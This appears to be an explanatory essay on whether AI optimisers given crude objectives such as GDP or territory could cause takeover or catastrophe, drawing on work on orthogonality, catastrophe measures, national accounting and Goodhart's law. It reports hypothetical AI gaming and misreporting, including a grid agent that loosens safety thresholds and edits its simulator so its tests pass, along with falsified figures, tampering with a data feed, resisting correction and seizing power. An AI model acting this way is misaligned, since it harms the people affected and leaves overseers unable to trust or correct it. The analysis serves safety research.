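# Whether capable optimisers with crude objectives such as GDP could cause large-scale catastrophe

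## The claim and the conditions it rests on

A long-standing worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is that a system could do what someone asked extremely well when the request was too simple. Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year, is a natural example because governments already use it to guide policy. Suppose a government gives a very capable AI system the goal of raising GDP and wide power to pursue it. The system drafts budgets, signs contracts, sets tax rates and runs state companies. Officials see the growth figures but can check only a small fraction of the decisions behind them.

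The takeover claim is that such a system would permanently take power over the country, or the world, away from people. The disruption claim is that it would cause mass death or lasting damage to the society without taking control. Both claims can also be made about systems that maximise other simple totals, such as the number of square kilometres a state holds.

The two claims need different evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and treats severe disruption as a weaker claim than any of these. It adds that disempowerment need not begin with a disaster and could happen through gradual delegation in a society that survives and stays rich.

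In the GDP case, the government gives the AI system some power at the outset. *AGI safety from first principles*, a report by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, distinguishes systems that pursue power as a means, systems that pursue it for its own sake, and systems that gain it without aiming at it, for example because humans hand it over. The takeover claim concerns the step from this initial power to power that nobody can revoke, since the system has not taken over while ministers can still withdraw what they gave it.

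### The terms

An *aggregate objective*, or crude objective, is a goal that scores the world by one simple total. A finance ministry with a growth target is a borderline case. It tries to raise a total, but it usually aims at a set figure rather than the most growth possible, and it weighs growth against inflation, the law and the next election. It is also doubtful whether a ministry counts as one agent. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom denied that corporations are superintelligences, partly because he considered them too loosely integrated to count as "intellects".

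A *proxy* is a measure that someone pursues in place of what people care about. GDP is a proxy if a government wants its citizens to live well and uses GDP because statisticians can count it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A thermostat also uses a proxy, the temperature at its sensor, for the comfort of the room, but it can only turn the heat on or off, so it has little chance to reach the set temperature while leaving the room uncomfortable.

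A *capable optimiser* is a system that reliably finds actions scoring high on its objective, including actions its designers did not foresee. The thermostat fails this test, since its designer could list everything it will do. Other systems are harder to classify. In *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a discussion published by Ngo, the investor Jaan Tallinn compares two short programs. A bitcoin miner keeps trying numbers until the scrambled output falls below a threshold, while the other program scrambles its input ten times and stops. Only the miner is searching, yet a mathematician could write down a function that the second program "maximises" too. Ngo concludes that the phrase "maximises a utility function" carries very little information, because one can fit such a function to any behaviour. The claim that a system optimises GDP must therefore mean something stronger,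 namely that the goal helps to predict what the system will do in new circumstances as well as old ones.

A *learned policy* is a rule, produced by training, that an AI system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue falls outside this definition to the extent that engineers wrote its rule for judging positions. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a mixed case because it combines learning with a planning algorithm. The distinction matters because a programmer can write a goal directly into a planner but can shape a neural network only indirectly, through training. Ngo thinks general AI systems are unlikely to contain an explicit formula for what they value, and notes that humans don't have one.

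*Scope* is how much of the world, and how long a period, a goal covers. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, commenting on Ngo's report, calls AlphaGo "only a little bit agenty" because, although it makes sense to describe the program as trying to win, its goal ends with the game and it takes no action outside the game to further it. Becoming a stronger player would not change that. "Raise GDP" leaves the scope open. It could mean this year's figure for one country, or all output everywhere, indefinitely. Ngo gives the example of someone trained to become the most important person in their tribe, who then learns that there are a million tribes. Their goal might stay limited to the first tribe or expand to include the others, and their success within the first tribe would not show which.

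### Paperclips, and whether intelligence brings good goals with it

The best-known precursor to the argument is Bostrom's thought experiment about paperclips. A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence, a machine far better than the best human minds in practically every field, and gives it the top goal of making paperclips. The machine converts the Earth, then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom also described a "false utopia" that looks desirable at the outset but in which people have irreversibly lost something essential to their flourishing. A GDP maximiser resembles this second story more closely, because many people take growth, unlike a count of paperclips, as a rough sign of welfare.

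The paperclip story shows that a trivial goal can have large effects. It is weak evidence for the takeover claim because it assumes most of what is in dispute. The machine has a single top goal by stipulation, and Bostrom supposes that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be unrivalled, able to bring about almost any outcome and to defeat anyone who interfered.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that, in principle, an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could have almost any final goal. This orthogonality thesis is his answer to the common objection that a very intelligent machine would see that its goal was stupid. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a system could fully understand that people dislike what it is doing and carry on, because that understanding need not change its goal. He allows some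 exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. A footnote in Bostrom's paper says that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent system an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. Readers often overlook this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes part of the confusion to the name, which suggests that intelligence and good goals are statistically uncorrelated. That reading invites the much stronger conclusion that building a well-behaved AI is extremely unlikely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis to support the more modest claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal,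 such as human welfare or an aversion to power.

Critics have disputed even the separation between intelligence and values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a fair description of organisms, but it does little to refute a claim about which artificial systems could exist. It may bear on which ones people are likely to build. The post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also holds that beliefs and values cannot be cleanly separated, and that some values shift as cognition improves. But it argues that the shift has a direction and that drives such as self-preservation are more than incidental tools for reaching arbitrary ends, which gives no reason to hope that intelligence will correct a crude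 goal.

So the thesis means we can't rely on a smart enough system to drop a crude goal, but it leaves open whether any real system would have one. Bostrom went further in 2012, writing that simple goals like counting grains of sand would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. That is plausible if engineers must write the goal out by hand. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we can't assume they must, because language models already show a good grasp of what people mean and what they would find abhorrent.

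### What counts as a catastrophe

Both claims need a standard for how bad an outcome has to be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, note that theorists usually compare an AI system with the best it could have done. This comparison cannot distinguish a disappointing outcome from a disastrous one. A system that doubles national income when it could have tripled it has fallen short, but the country is still richer. Comparison with the worst possible outcome doesn't work either, because only a capable and malicious agent would aim for that, and the worry here is about indifference. People who clear a rainforest harm its animals as a side effect, but far less than they would if they set out to torture them.

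Marklund and colleagues therefore use two other reference points. *Baseline value* is how well things go, by people's own preferences, if the system is never deployed. *Orthogonal value* is the value of a trajectory, a whole future course of the world, that has nothing to do with those preferences. Formally, the trajectory comes from the simplest probability distribution available, the one that the shortest computer program can describe, and it is statistically independent of what people want. Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η (eta, a number from 0 to 1) if

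V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

The definition makes sense only where the baseline is above the orthogonal value. It normally is, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, since it leaves the world worse than the baseline, but the loss is a tiny fraction of the distance to the orthogonal value, so it is not a catastrophe. At η = 1, the world is no better than an arbitrary arrangement of matter.

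The paper's main illustration is the computer game Minecraft, in which a player has slowly built a city on a grid of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block. A very short program can fill every cell at random, and another can fill every cell with air. Either would destroy the city. But random blocks are very unlikely to form buildings the player would detest, so even the random result is far better than the worst case.

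In a toy world of 48 by 48 squares, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is zero. About 4.1 of that baseline comes from the good position people have already reached, and about 3.7 from the improvement they would go on to make. An agent that froze this world without destroying anything would therefore be catastrophic to degree 0.47. The figures depend on arbitrary settings, but with GDP too, stopping a society from improving can count as a catastrophe even if nothing is destroyed.

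The definition measures expected performance before deployment, so a one per cent chance of total ruin, with the baseline otherwise intact, gets the same score as the certain loss of a hundredth of the gap. Judging a particular event means applying the scale to what actually happened. The definition also uses a single designer's preferences, and a government's preferences may differ from its people's. In the discussion Ngo published, the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that "human goals" refers to anything, since most people mainly want to benefit themselves and those close to them. Tallinn replies that almost everyone would agree that getting rid of the atmosphere is bad. They can both be right, because disagreement about values makes outcomes hard to score near the top of the scale, where one group's loss may be another's gain, but matters much less near the bottom.

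A takeover need not be a catastrophe by this measure. A system that held power irrevocably but governed well would push value below the baseline only to the extent that people care about governing themselves.

### Five conditions for a takeover

Arguments about AI takeover are easier to test when split into premises. Joe Carlsmith uses six, from the feasibility of powerful AI agents to the claim that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and Thorstad takes his formulation as the leading one. For a capable optimiser with an aggregate objective, the takeover claim requires the following conditions.

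1. The aggregate parts from human interests when a system pushes it hard. It is not enough for GDP to be an imperfect measure. The gap has to become wide enough, at the levels a capable optimiser could reach, for the result to count as a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues prove results of this kind for objectives fixed in advance, under assumptions that need separate scrutiny.

2. The system really pursues the aggregate, at large scope. Receiving an instruction is different from having a goal. A system that reads "raise GDP" as a decent civil servant would, with all the limits nobody bothered to write down, fails this condition however capable it is. So does one that cares only about the next quarterly figure.

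3. Seizing control serves the aggregate, and serves it better than working within the rules, once the costs and the chance of failure are in the balance. Thorstad warns against inferring pursuit from usefulness. Money would help with many of his goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. And a modest appetite for power is still a long way from an appetite for permanent control over everyone.

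4. The system is competent in situations it never practised. Training can include budgets and negotiations, and perhaps simulated coups, but no real one. What matters is attainability, the chance that a capable agent aiming at a given outcome can bring it about, and a system may be superb at fiscal policy while its attempt at a seizure of power collapses in the first hour.

5. Nobody stops it in time. Capability alone does not settle this. Sienicki and Sienicki compare it with the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to monitor, constrain and interrupt a system. They add that a widening gap between the two does not by itself show that control has failed, since the safeguards may have had margin to spare.

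The takeover claim needs all five conditions to hold, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the claim would have a probability of about 33 per cent. The chances must be conditional because the conditions are related. A system able to plan a seizure of power is probably also harder to stop, so multiplying the separate probabilities as if the conditions were unrelated would make the total too low. A low total would not show that AI systems in general are safe, because they could gain power by other routes, including human misuse.

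### What the disruption claim can do without

The disruption claim does not depend on condition 3, because a system that never seeks more authority can still do severe damage with the authority it already has.

It also needs only a weak form of condition 2. The system has to act on the aggregate within its remit, but its goal does not have to cover the world or be insatiable. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Ngo's commenters, uses the European conquest of the Americas to argue this. Europeans valued cheaper cotton far less than their own health and freedom, and it ranked low among the things they valued. But they had absolute power over the people they enslaved and did not care much about them, so a little more money was enough of a motive. His other example is factory farms, which exist because buyers would rather pay $4 than $7 for a pound of beef. Ngo agreed and planned to reformulate his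 report to allow for this kind of harm.

Most of condition 4 is also unnecessary, since a system that allocates public money could ruin a region through the kind of decisions it makes every day. Incompetence may even add to the danger. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues trace catastrophic risk to extraordinary competence, and remark that their grid agent, acting at random, would struggle to get a single code change accepted. That holds where people filter an agent's actions, but a system with standing authority to move funds and close hospitals faces no such filter. Marklund and colleagues also concede, in their paper on catastrophic performance, that random actions could do very great damage in some environments.

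Conditions 1 and 5 still apply. The aggregate must diverge from what people need by enough to kill on a large scale or cripple a society, and people must fail to stop the process. A takeover has to succeed against people trying to prevent it, but disruption can continue because officials notice it late, or because the growth figures look good and they have no reason to look further. Damage to a society lasts only if repair also fails.

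## What GDP and territory count, and what they leave out

How far a capable optimiser with a growth target could depart from what people want depends on what GDP includes. *Fundamental Concepts* (2019), a handbook chapter from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), sets out the rules for the United States. Most countries calculate GDP in much the same way because their statisticians follow a shared manual, the System of National Accounts (SNA). According to the United Nations, the 2025 edition covers subjects such as digitalisation in more detail but keeps the basic framework of the 2008 edition.

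### How statisticians calculate GDP

GDP counts final products and leaves out intermediate ones, which firms use up in making something else. A new car counts at its full price, so its tyres are not counted separately. In 2007 the gross output of the US economy, which counts the tyres twice, was $26.2 trillion, while GDP was $14.5 trillion.

The usual breakdown is by who buys the final products:

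GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is household consumption. I is private investment, which means new buildings, machinery, software and research, plus any increase in stocks of unsold goods. Buying shares doesn't count. G is what the government spends on providing services and on investment. X is exports and M is imports, which statisticians subtract because C, I and G include foreign-made goods. In principle, adding up the incomes that people and firms earn from production gives the same total.

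*Nominal* GDP is measured in current prices. If every price and wage doubled, nominal GDP would double even though output hadn't changed. *Real* GDP removes the effect of price changes. To calculate its growth, BEA uses the Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of quantity growth measured at the earlier period's prices and at the later period's prices. Improvements in quality count as increases in quantity, so statisticians have to judge how much better this year's phones are than last year's.

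The services of courts, police forces and free schools have no market price, so statisticians value them at what they cost to produce. This convention is sensible, but it counts a teacher's salary as output whether or not the pupils learn anything. A ministry can add to GDP by hiring twice as many inspectors to carry out the same inspections.

### What GDP leaves out

The UN Statistics Division's *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter of the 2025 manual, acknowledges that people treat GDP as a measure of well-being, though those who compile national accounts routinely advise against it. GDP leaves out leisure, so it rises if people give up their weekends to work. It counts an operation but not the good health that would have made the operation unnecessary. It also omits the cooking, cleaning and childcare that families do for themselves.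 If two neighbours pay each other for childcare instead of minding their own children, GDP rises by both fees. Because GDP is a total, it is the same whether a billion dollars' worth of goods goes to one household or to a million.

These rules also count felling trees in a wild forest as production, but not the trees' growth. GDP is "gross" because statisticians do not subtract the wear on buildings and machines. Net domestic product does subtract it. The IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) gives experimental estimates that also subtract the approximate depletion of natural resources, following the 2025 rules.

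Even US net product does not fall directly when a hurricane flattens a city, because since 2009 BEA has not counted the destruction of buildings and equipment in a disaster as depreciation. Output falls afterwards if factories were destroyed, and rebuilding raises it again. An agent that maximised GDP or net product would therefore lose only the city's future production by destroying it.

### Ways to raise the figure

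People who support a growth target hope for things like better crops, cheaper energy and medicines that work. A maximiser could raise output that way, but it could also do so by sacrificing things that GDP omits, for instance by imposing seventy-hour weeks or clearing every forest with saleable timber. It might also have machines produce mainly for other machines.

An optimiser could also raise GDP by changing the accounting rules. In 2013 the BEA began to treat spending on research and development as investment, which raised measured GDP without anyone doing more research. The 2025 manual extends this treatment to data. Data that a firm produces for its own long-term use now counts as capital formation, so a firm can add to GDP by recording and storing information it never sells (Singh, 2025). According to a background paper from the UN Statistics Division, the new treatment of data and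 marketing assets will affect GDP, possibly significantly. Statisticians had good reasons for these changes, but a system with influence over the rules could press for unjustified ones. In Resilience's *Artificial Intelligence and the Utility Monster* (2018), the energy researcher Carey King suggests that a society bent on raising GDP might start counting activities, such as prostitution, that had gone uncounted for centuries.

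Finally, the system could falsify the results, as officials have done when their careers depended on output.

Whether a given method of raising GDP works depends on which quantity the system is optimising. It could be the economic quantity that today's rules would record if statisticians measured everything perfectly, the number that the statistics office publishes, or the signal that the system receives.

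| Method | Economic quantity | Published number | Signal to the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth that people want | rises | rises | rises |
| Growth at the cost of omitted things | rises | rises | rises |
| Production by and for machines | rises | rises | rises |
| Looser accounting rules | unchanged | rises | rises |
| False figures at the statistics office | unchanged | rises | rises |
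| Tampering with the system's own data feed | unchanged | unchanged | rises |

The table assumes that figures are reported honestly, except where the method is itself a fraud. A system that pursued actual GDP would gain nothing from false figures and might need accurate ones for planning. If it pursued only the reported figure, it could succeed by editing a file and would then have much less reason to cover a country in factories, though it might still resist attempts to correct the file.

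### Whether GDP needs living people

Household consumption requires households, although BEA's category of "persons" also includes some non-profit institutions and private trust funds. Investment requires only firms that acquire new assets. Government spending requires a government, but nobody has to use the government's services, because statisticians value them at cost. Exports require a recipient abroad, but the recipient doesn't have to pay, since goods that residents give to foreigners count. Exports and imports cancel out for the world as a whole, so they cannot raise world GDP.

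Slate Star Codex's blog essay *Ascended Economy?* describes two hypothetical companies, one that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. They trade with each other indefinitely, whether or not anybody else wants either product. GDP counts the robots in full as investment but excludes the steel used to make them, because it is an intermediate product.

A simple hypothetical economy shows how far this could go. It has no government or foreign trade, machines do all the work, and prices never change, so real and nominal GDP are the same. Each year the machines produce goods worth half the value of the machine stock, and a tenth of the stock wears out. In year 1 households consume 80 of the 100 units produced, and the other 20 replace worn-out machines. A system seeking higher GDP then shifts production from consumer goods to machines.

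| Year | Machines at start | Household consumption | Investment | GDP | Net domestic product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 230 | 20 | 95 | 115 | 92 |
| 4 | 302 | 0 | 151 | 151 | 121 |
| 5 | 423 | 0 | 211 | 211 | 169 |

By year 4 people have nothing to eat, yet GDP is 51 per cent higher than when everyone was fed, and it then grows by 40 per cent a year. Net domestic product also rises, so switching to it would not help. Household consumption would have shown the collapse in year 2. IPSP (2026), a policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, recommends supplementing GDP with household income and consumption figures from the same accounts, though the brief is about social progress rather than runaway machines.

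The example simplifies the system's task by assuming that ore, energy and land never run short. Its prices are also doubtful, because the "market value" in the definition of GDP suggests a willing buyer, and a system that runs both the steel mill and the robot factory can set any price between them. National accountants already face a version of this problem when firms make equipment for themselves, and they value that equipment using the price of similar products or the cost of production. They could probably use the same methods to include a machine economy's output in GDP, though the resulting figure would mean very little.

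The economist Anton Korinek, quoted in UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, says that "humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", and that the economic function is the same. The national accounts, however, treat a household's food as final consumption and a commercial data centre's electricity as an intermediate input. AI systems could count as final buyers if a legislature gave them the status of households. Their electricity would then become final consumption, and GDP would rise with no change in what anybody produced. In his 2018 slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek also claims to demonstrate that a "machine-only" economy is feasible. So the present rules do not strictly require living people, except to fill one of GDP's four components, but they do require "institutional units", such as companies and governments, to take responsibility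 for production. The accounting manual was not written to settle whether a company still exists when all its owners are dead.

Production could also shift towards making more machines without anyone intending it. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which AI can make either consumer goods or copies of itself. In the model, some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should, and when nobody can reliably tell them from well-behaved machines, prices fail to direct resources properly.

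A GDP maximiser would not necessarily begin by abandoning human customers, because losing their spending could lower GDP. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas works through a case in which automation destroys wages and therefore much of the demand for what the machines produce. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners of capital, who already have most of what they want, spend 20. When labour's share of income falls from 60 per cent to 5 per cent, real GDP drops from 100 to about 52, although the economy could produce far more. Imas considers such a fall unlikely, because people keep finding new things to want and governments would intervene.

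That version of the model rules out investment. When Imas adds it, preventing the fall requires investment to exceed half of all output, which is unrealistic unless far more projects become profitable. A GDP maximiser in charge of the investment budget would not need the projects to be profitable. It could fill the gap by investing in machines, or tax the owners and give everyone else money to spend. Redistribution would be the humane policy, and also the easier one while shops and factories still serve people. So a growth target gives a system some reason to keep people solvent at first, but less once machines can absorb output more easily than people can.

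### Why "maximise GDP" is less definite than it sounds

Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technology could in principle accelerate enormously while real GDP growth barely changed. This is possible because real GDP growth weights the growth of each product by how much people spend on it.

Suppose someone invents a treatment to slow ageing, and people want it so much that they spend 98 per cent of their income on it. Output of the treatment then stays flat, while output of everything else doubles every year and its price halves, so its share of spending stays at 2 per cent. The economy grows by 2 per cent at last year's prices and by about 1 per cent at this year's, so real growth is about 1.5 per cent a year by the Fisher index. Without the treatment, the same doubling would have counted as 100 per cent growth. People are better off with the treatment,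 since they were free not to buy it, yet measured growth is far lower.

A related effect is Baumol's cost disease, in which industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending. The example depends on what people want, not on any task that only humans can do. If people kept wanting things that machines can easily make more of, real GDP would grow very fast.

A system that maximises real GDP could do so partly by suppressing the treatment. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* finds a more extreme version of this in a family of economic growth models, almost all of which imply that quickly shrinking the range of products would allow infinite real GDP in arbitrarily little time. This suggests a fault in the models more than a real opportunity, but a system that planned with such a model might act on it.

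Other work would suggest launching new products constantly rather than banning them. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, explains steady growth by a constant flow of new goods, and *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety* shows that, under the accounting rules, GDP can keep doubling on such a flow. A maximiser's policy might therefore depend on which model it used.

The time horizon also matters, because automation could lower GDP before raising it. *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive* presents a model in which firms can use an old technology that needs both workers and machinery, or an automated one that needs only machinery. As automation improves, firms move machinery over to it and wages fall. People then choose to work less, and below a certain wage they stop working. Over an intermediate range of improvement, the lost labour outweighs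 the gain from better automation, so GDP falls until nobody works. After that it rises and eventually passes its old level. If people start out working half as much as they could, the drop is 8 per cent, about twice the fall in US GDP in the 2008 recession.

The model assumes that the total stock of machinery is fixed and that workers own none of it. One commenter objected that people who saw automation coming might work more, to build up savings while they still could. But if the model is even roughly right, the best way to maximise GDP depends on the period being measured. A system maximising next year's GDP would hold automation back, or make people keep working for wages they would rather refuse, while one maximising the total over fifty years would continue automating despite the slump.

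The objective could also be either total GDP or GDP per person. In a fully automated economy, GDP per person rises if people die and the machines keep running.

### Territory and paperclips

Territory is a simpler objective than GDP because measuring it requires no price index and no decision about whether a new product counts. Its definition is still somewhat ambiguous, since a state can claim land that it does not control. Someone could also falsify a map as easily as a growth figure. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, and states already hold or claim nearly all of it. A maximiser can drain some marshes and reclaim some coast, but any large gain has to come from another holder.

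This puts a territory maximiser in conflict with every other state from the start. But one country's GDP growth need not shrink another's, and rich neighbours make good customers. A GDP maximiser comes into conflict with people when its production competes with them for land or energy, when it takes away things they value more than output, or when they try to stop it. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser could also begin peacefully, by buying steel. Territory is limited by the size of the planet, unless other planets count, while paperclips and GDP have no limit as obvious. The limit on territory is little comfort, because a maximiser reaches it only by holding the whole world.

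A square kilometre of territory counts the same whether or not anyone lives on it. A territory maximiser would have a use for people as soldiers, settlers and administrators until machines could do those jobs, but it would have no use for them as consumers. Neither would a paperclip maximiser. Of the three, only a GDP maximiser currently gains from having people who can afford to buy things.

Still, a GDP target for a single country can give an optimiser a reason to seek territory. As BEA explains, domestic product covers production inside the country's borders, whoever owns the factories. Annexing a neighbour would therefore add the neighbour's output to the total, even if no one produced anything more. Annexation would not help meet a target for world GDP, because moving a border leaves the world total unchanged.

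### Whether growth is already a misaligned objective

Post-growth economists, who oppose treating GDP growth as a goal for rich countries, think human institutions already make the mistake that people fear a machine would make. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for opposing that goal: economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, extra income does little for well-being once people have met their needs, and growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway. They also argue that developing very capable AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would amount to training it to pursue growth, and that a superintelligent system might come to treat people as resources for its own expansion.

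O'Neill and colleagues propose *satisficing* instead, which means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single objective to the extreme. The thresholds come from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" framework, which sets a minimum for human needs and a maximum for pressure on the environment. They find it harder to imagine a paperclip-style disaster from an AI given the task of "getting us into the Doughnut" than from one told to maximise GDP. This seems right for the most obvious disasters. The machine economy in the table would fall below the minimum for human needs by year 4 at the latest, because no quantity of robots makes up for a lack of food. But it is much easier to give everyone enough within environmental limits if there are very few people, so a capable optimiser would also need a rule against reducing their number.

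The argument is weaker when it moves from a growth-seeking economy to a growth-seeking machine. Companies can pursue profit by training AI systems to be useful to customers, but those systems won't necessarily pursue profit themselves, let alone GDP. O'Neill and colleagues do not explain how the goal would pass from the economy to the machine. Their argument is more persuasive about what firms and governments might ask AI systems to do.

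The main reply to the post-growth case is that GDP has tracked welfare well so far. People in richer countries generally live longer, lose fewer children and spend more years in school. Those who claim that income matters little once people have met their needs accept much of this for poorer countries. King asks whether we could tell our world from one run by a superintelligent GDP maximiser. In most rich countries we could, because governments limit working hours, pay pensions to people who produce nothing for the market and protect forests they could sell for timber.

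But GDP and welfare rose together while people did most of the work and bought most of the output. More production usually meant more wages, and people spent most of the money on things they wanted. In an economy where machines do the work and buy the output, there is no comparable reason for GDP and welfare to rise together. Researchers have formally studied when this kind of link between a proxy and its target breaks.

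## When maximising a proxy makes people worse off

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's own, narrower version was that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Neither version explains why a measure fails or how much harm follows. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of failure, all of which could apply to GDP.

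### Four ways for GDP and welfare to separate

*Regressional* failure happens because an imperfect measure is partly noise. Suppose a government tests a different policy in each of a hundred provinces, then adopts the one from the province that grew fastest. Some of that province's lead was luck or measurement error. If true gains and errors are equally variable and both follow a bell curve, the winning policy will on average deliver half its measured lead. The government will get less growth than it expected, but still a better policy than average.

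*Extremal* failure happens when someone pushes the measure far beyond the range in which people have seen it track the goal. The connection may have been a simplification that worked only within that range, or the underlying process may change, as it would if machines came to sell mainly to each other.

*Causal* failure happens when an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Healthy people can work longer hours, and longer hours raise output, so high GDP is some evidence of good health. A government that orders everyone to work longer raises GDP without making anyone healthier. The crudest form is overwriting the GDP figure at the statistics office.

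*Adversarial* failure involves a second agent with its own goals. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. A government that rewards an AI system for growth is in the same position as the British. The system may also have an entirely different goal and raise GDP only while officials judge it by GDP.

The damage these failures do depends partly on how large the errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the gap between measure and goal as random and prove that if its distribution has a heavy enough tail, meaning that very large gaps are common enough, further optimisation becomes useless (the "weak" law) or harmful (the "strong" law). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a catastrophic case of the strong law, in which the expected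 value of the goal falls without limit.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also describes a harmless case, in which the correlation between proxy and goal can vanish while the goal still reaches its maximum. In a country so rich that everyone already had all they wanted, differences in GDP would carry no information about welfare, but nobody would be worse off. So a broken correlation isn't enough to establish harm. For GDP, harm depends on whether the policies with the very highest growth would mostly produce things people want or mostly produce machines, and nobody has data on that.

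### Limited resources and omitted goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain where large gaps could come from. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their welfare U rises with each of them. A cost C also rises with each attribute, and because resources are limited, only states where C is zero or less are feasible. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives a robot an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot moves the world through feasible states towards the highest possible score on that objective.

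If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could reduce it a little, spend the freed resources on an included attribute and score higher.

That outcome might still be acceptable, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for the conditions under which welfare ends up arbitrarily low. Their condition is that, for every welfare level u, the set of states with C ≤ 0 and U ≥ u is *compact*. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for any incomplete objective of this kind, any omitted attribute and any level u, the robot pushes welfare down to u or below when the attribute's floor is low enough.

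The condition depends mainly on diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, it holds if the welfare gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The robot then keeps trading even though each trade harms people more than the last.

An example with two attributes comes from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Let x be marketed output and y be leisure, in arbitrary units. Welfare is x + y, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit costs twice as much as the one before. The best feasible point is x = y ≈ 3.32, with welfare of about 6.64. An agent that maximises output alone takes leisure to its floor:

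| Floor on leisure | Final output | Final welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

A floor below zero means people can lose more than their free time, for example through exhaustion and injury. Output hardly changes from the top of the table to the bottom because it can never exceed 4.32, yet the agent makes all of these trades. Even with the floor at zero, it gives up the last unit of leisure for about 0.08 units of output.

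GDP fits the model imperfectly because household consumption is part of GDP and so, unlike leisure, isn't an omitted attribute. But one can adapt the model by treating total output as the included attribute and the amount that reaches households as an omitted one.

The assumption that every good thing uses up resources is a bigger problem. In today's economies, many things that GDP omits also raise it, because healthy and rested people get more done. A GDP maximiser would therefore protect people's health as long as doing so raised GDP. The assumption becomes realistic when machines can do the work, because feeding and housing people then takes resources from production and adds little to it.

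### Neth's weaker conditions

Neth, a philosopher, thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak, because harm is guaranteed only if the floors are low enough. If people in the example start with two units each of output and leisure, their welfare is 4. With the floor at zero, the output maximiser takes all their leisure but leaves them slightly better off, at 4.25. Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any measure of welfare with a lower limit, and a proxy can surely fail badly even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

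Neth proposes two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in the best feasible states, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then falls short of the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they are today. For example, if people start with three units of output and three of leisure, Actual Balance holds, and maximising the proxy lowers their welfare from 6 to 4.25.

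Actual Balance is easy to accept for GDP, because breathable air is an omitted attribute and no amount of output would compensate people for having none. It is harder to accept that a real system would reach the floor. Neth acknowledges that the results concern only the long run and don't show how quickly things get worse. Actual Balance also gives only the direction of the change, so a further argument must show that the loss would be catastrophic.

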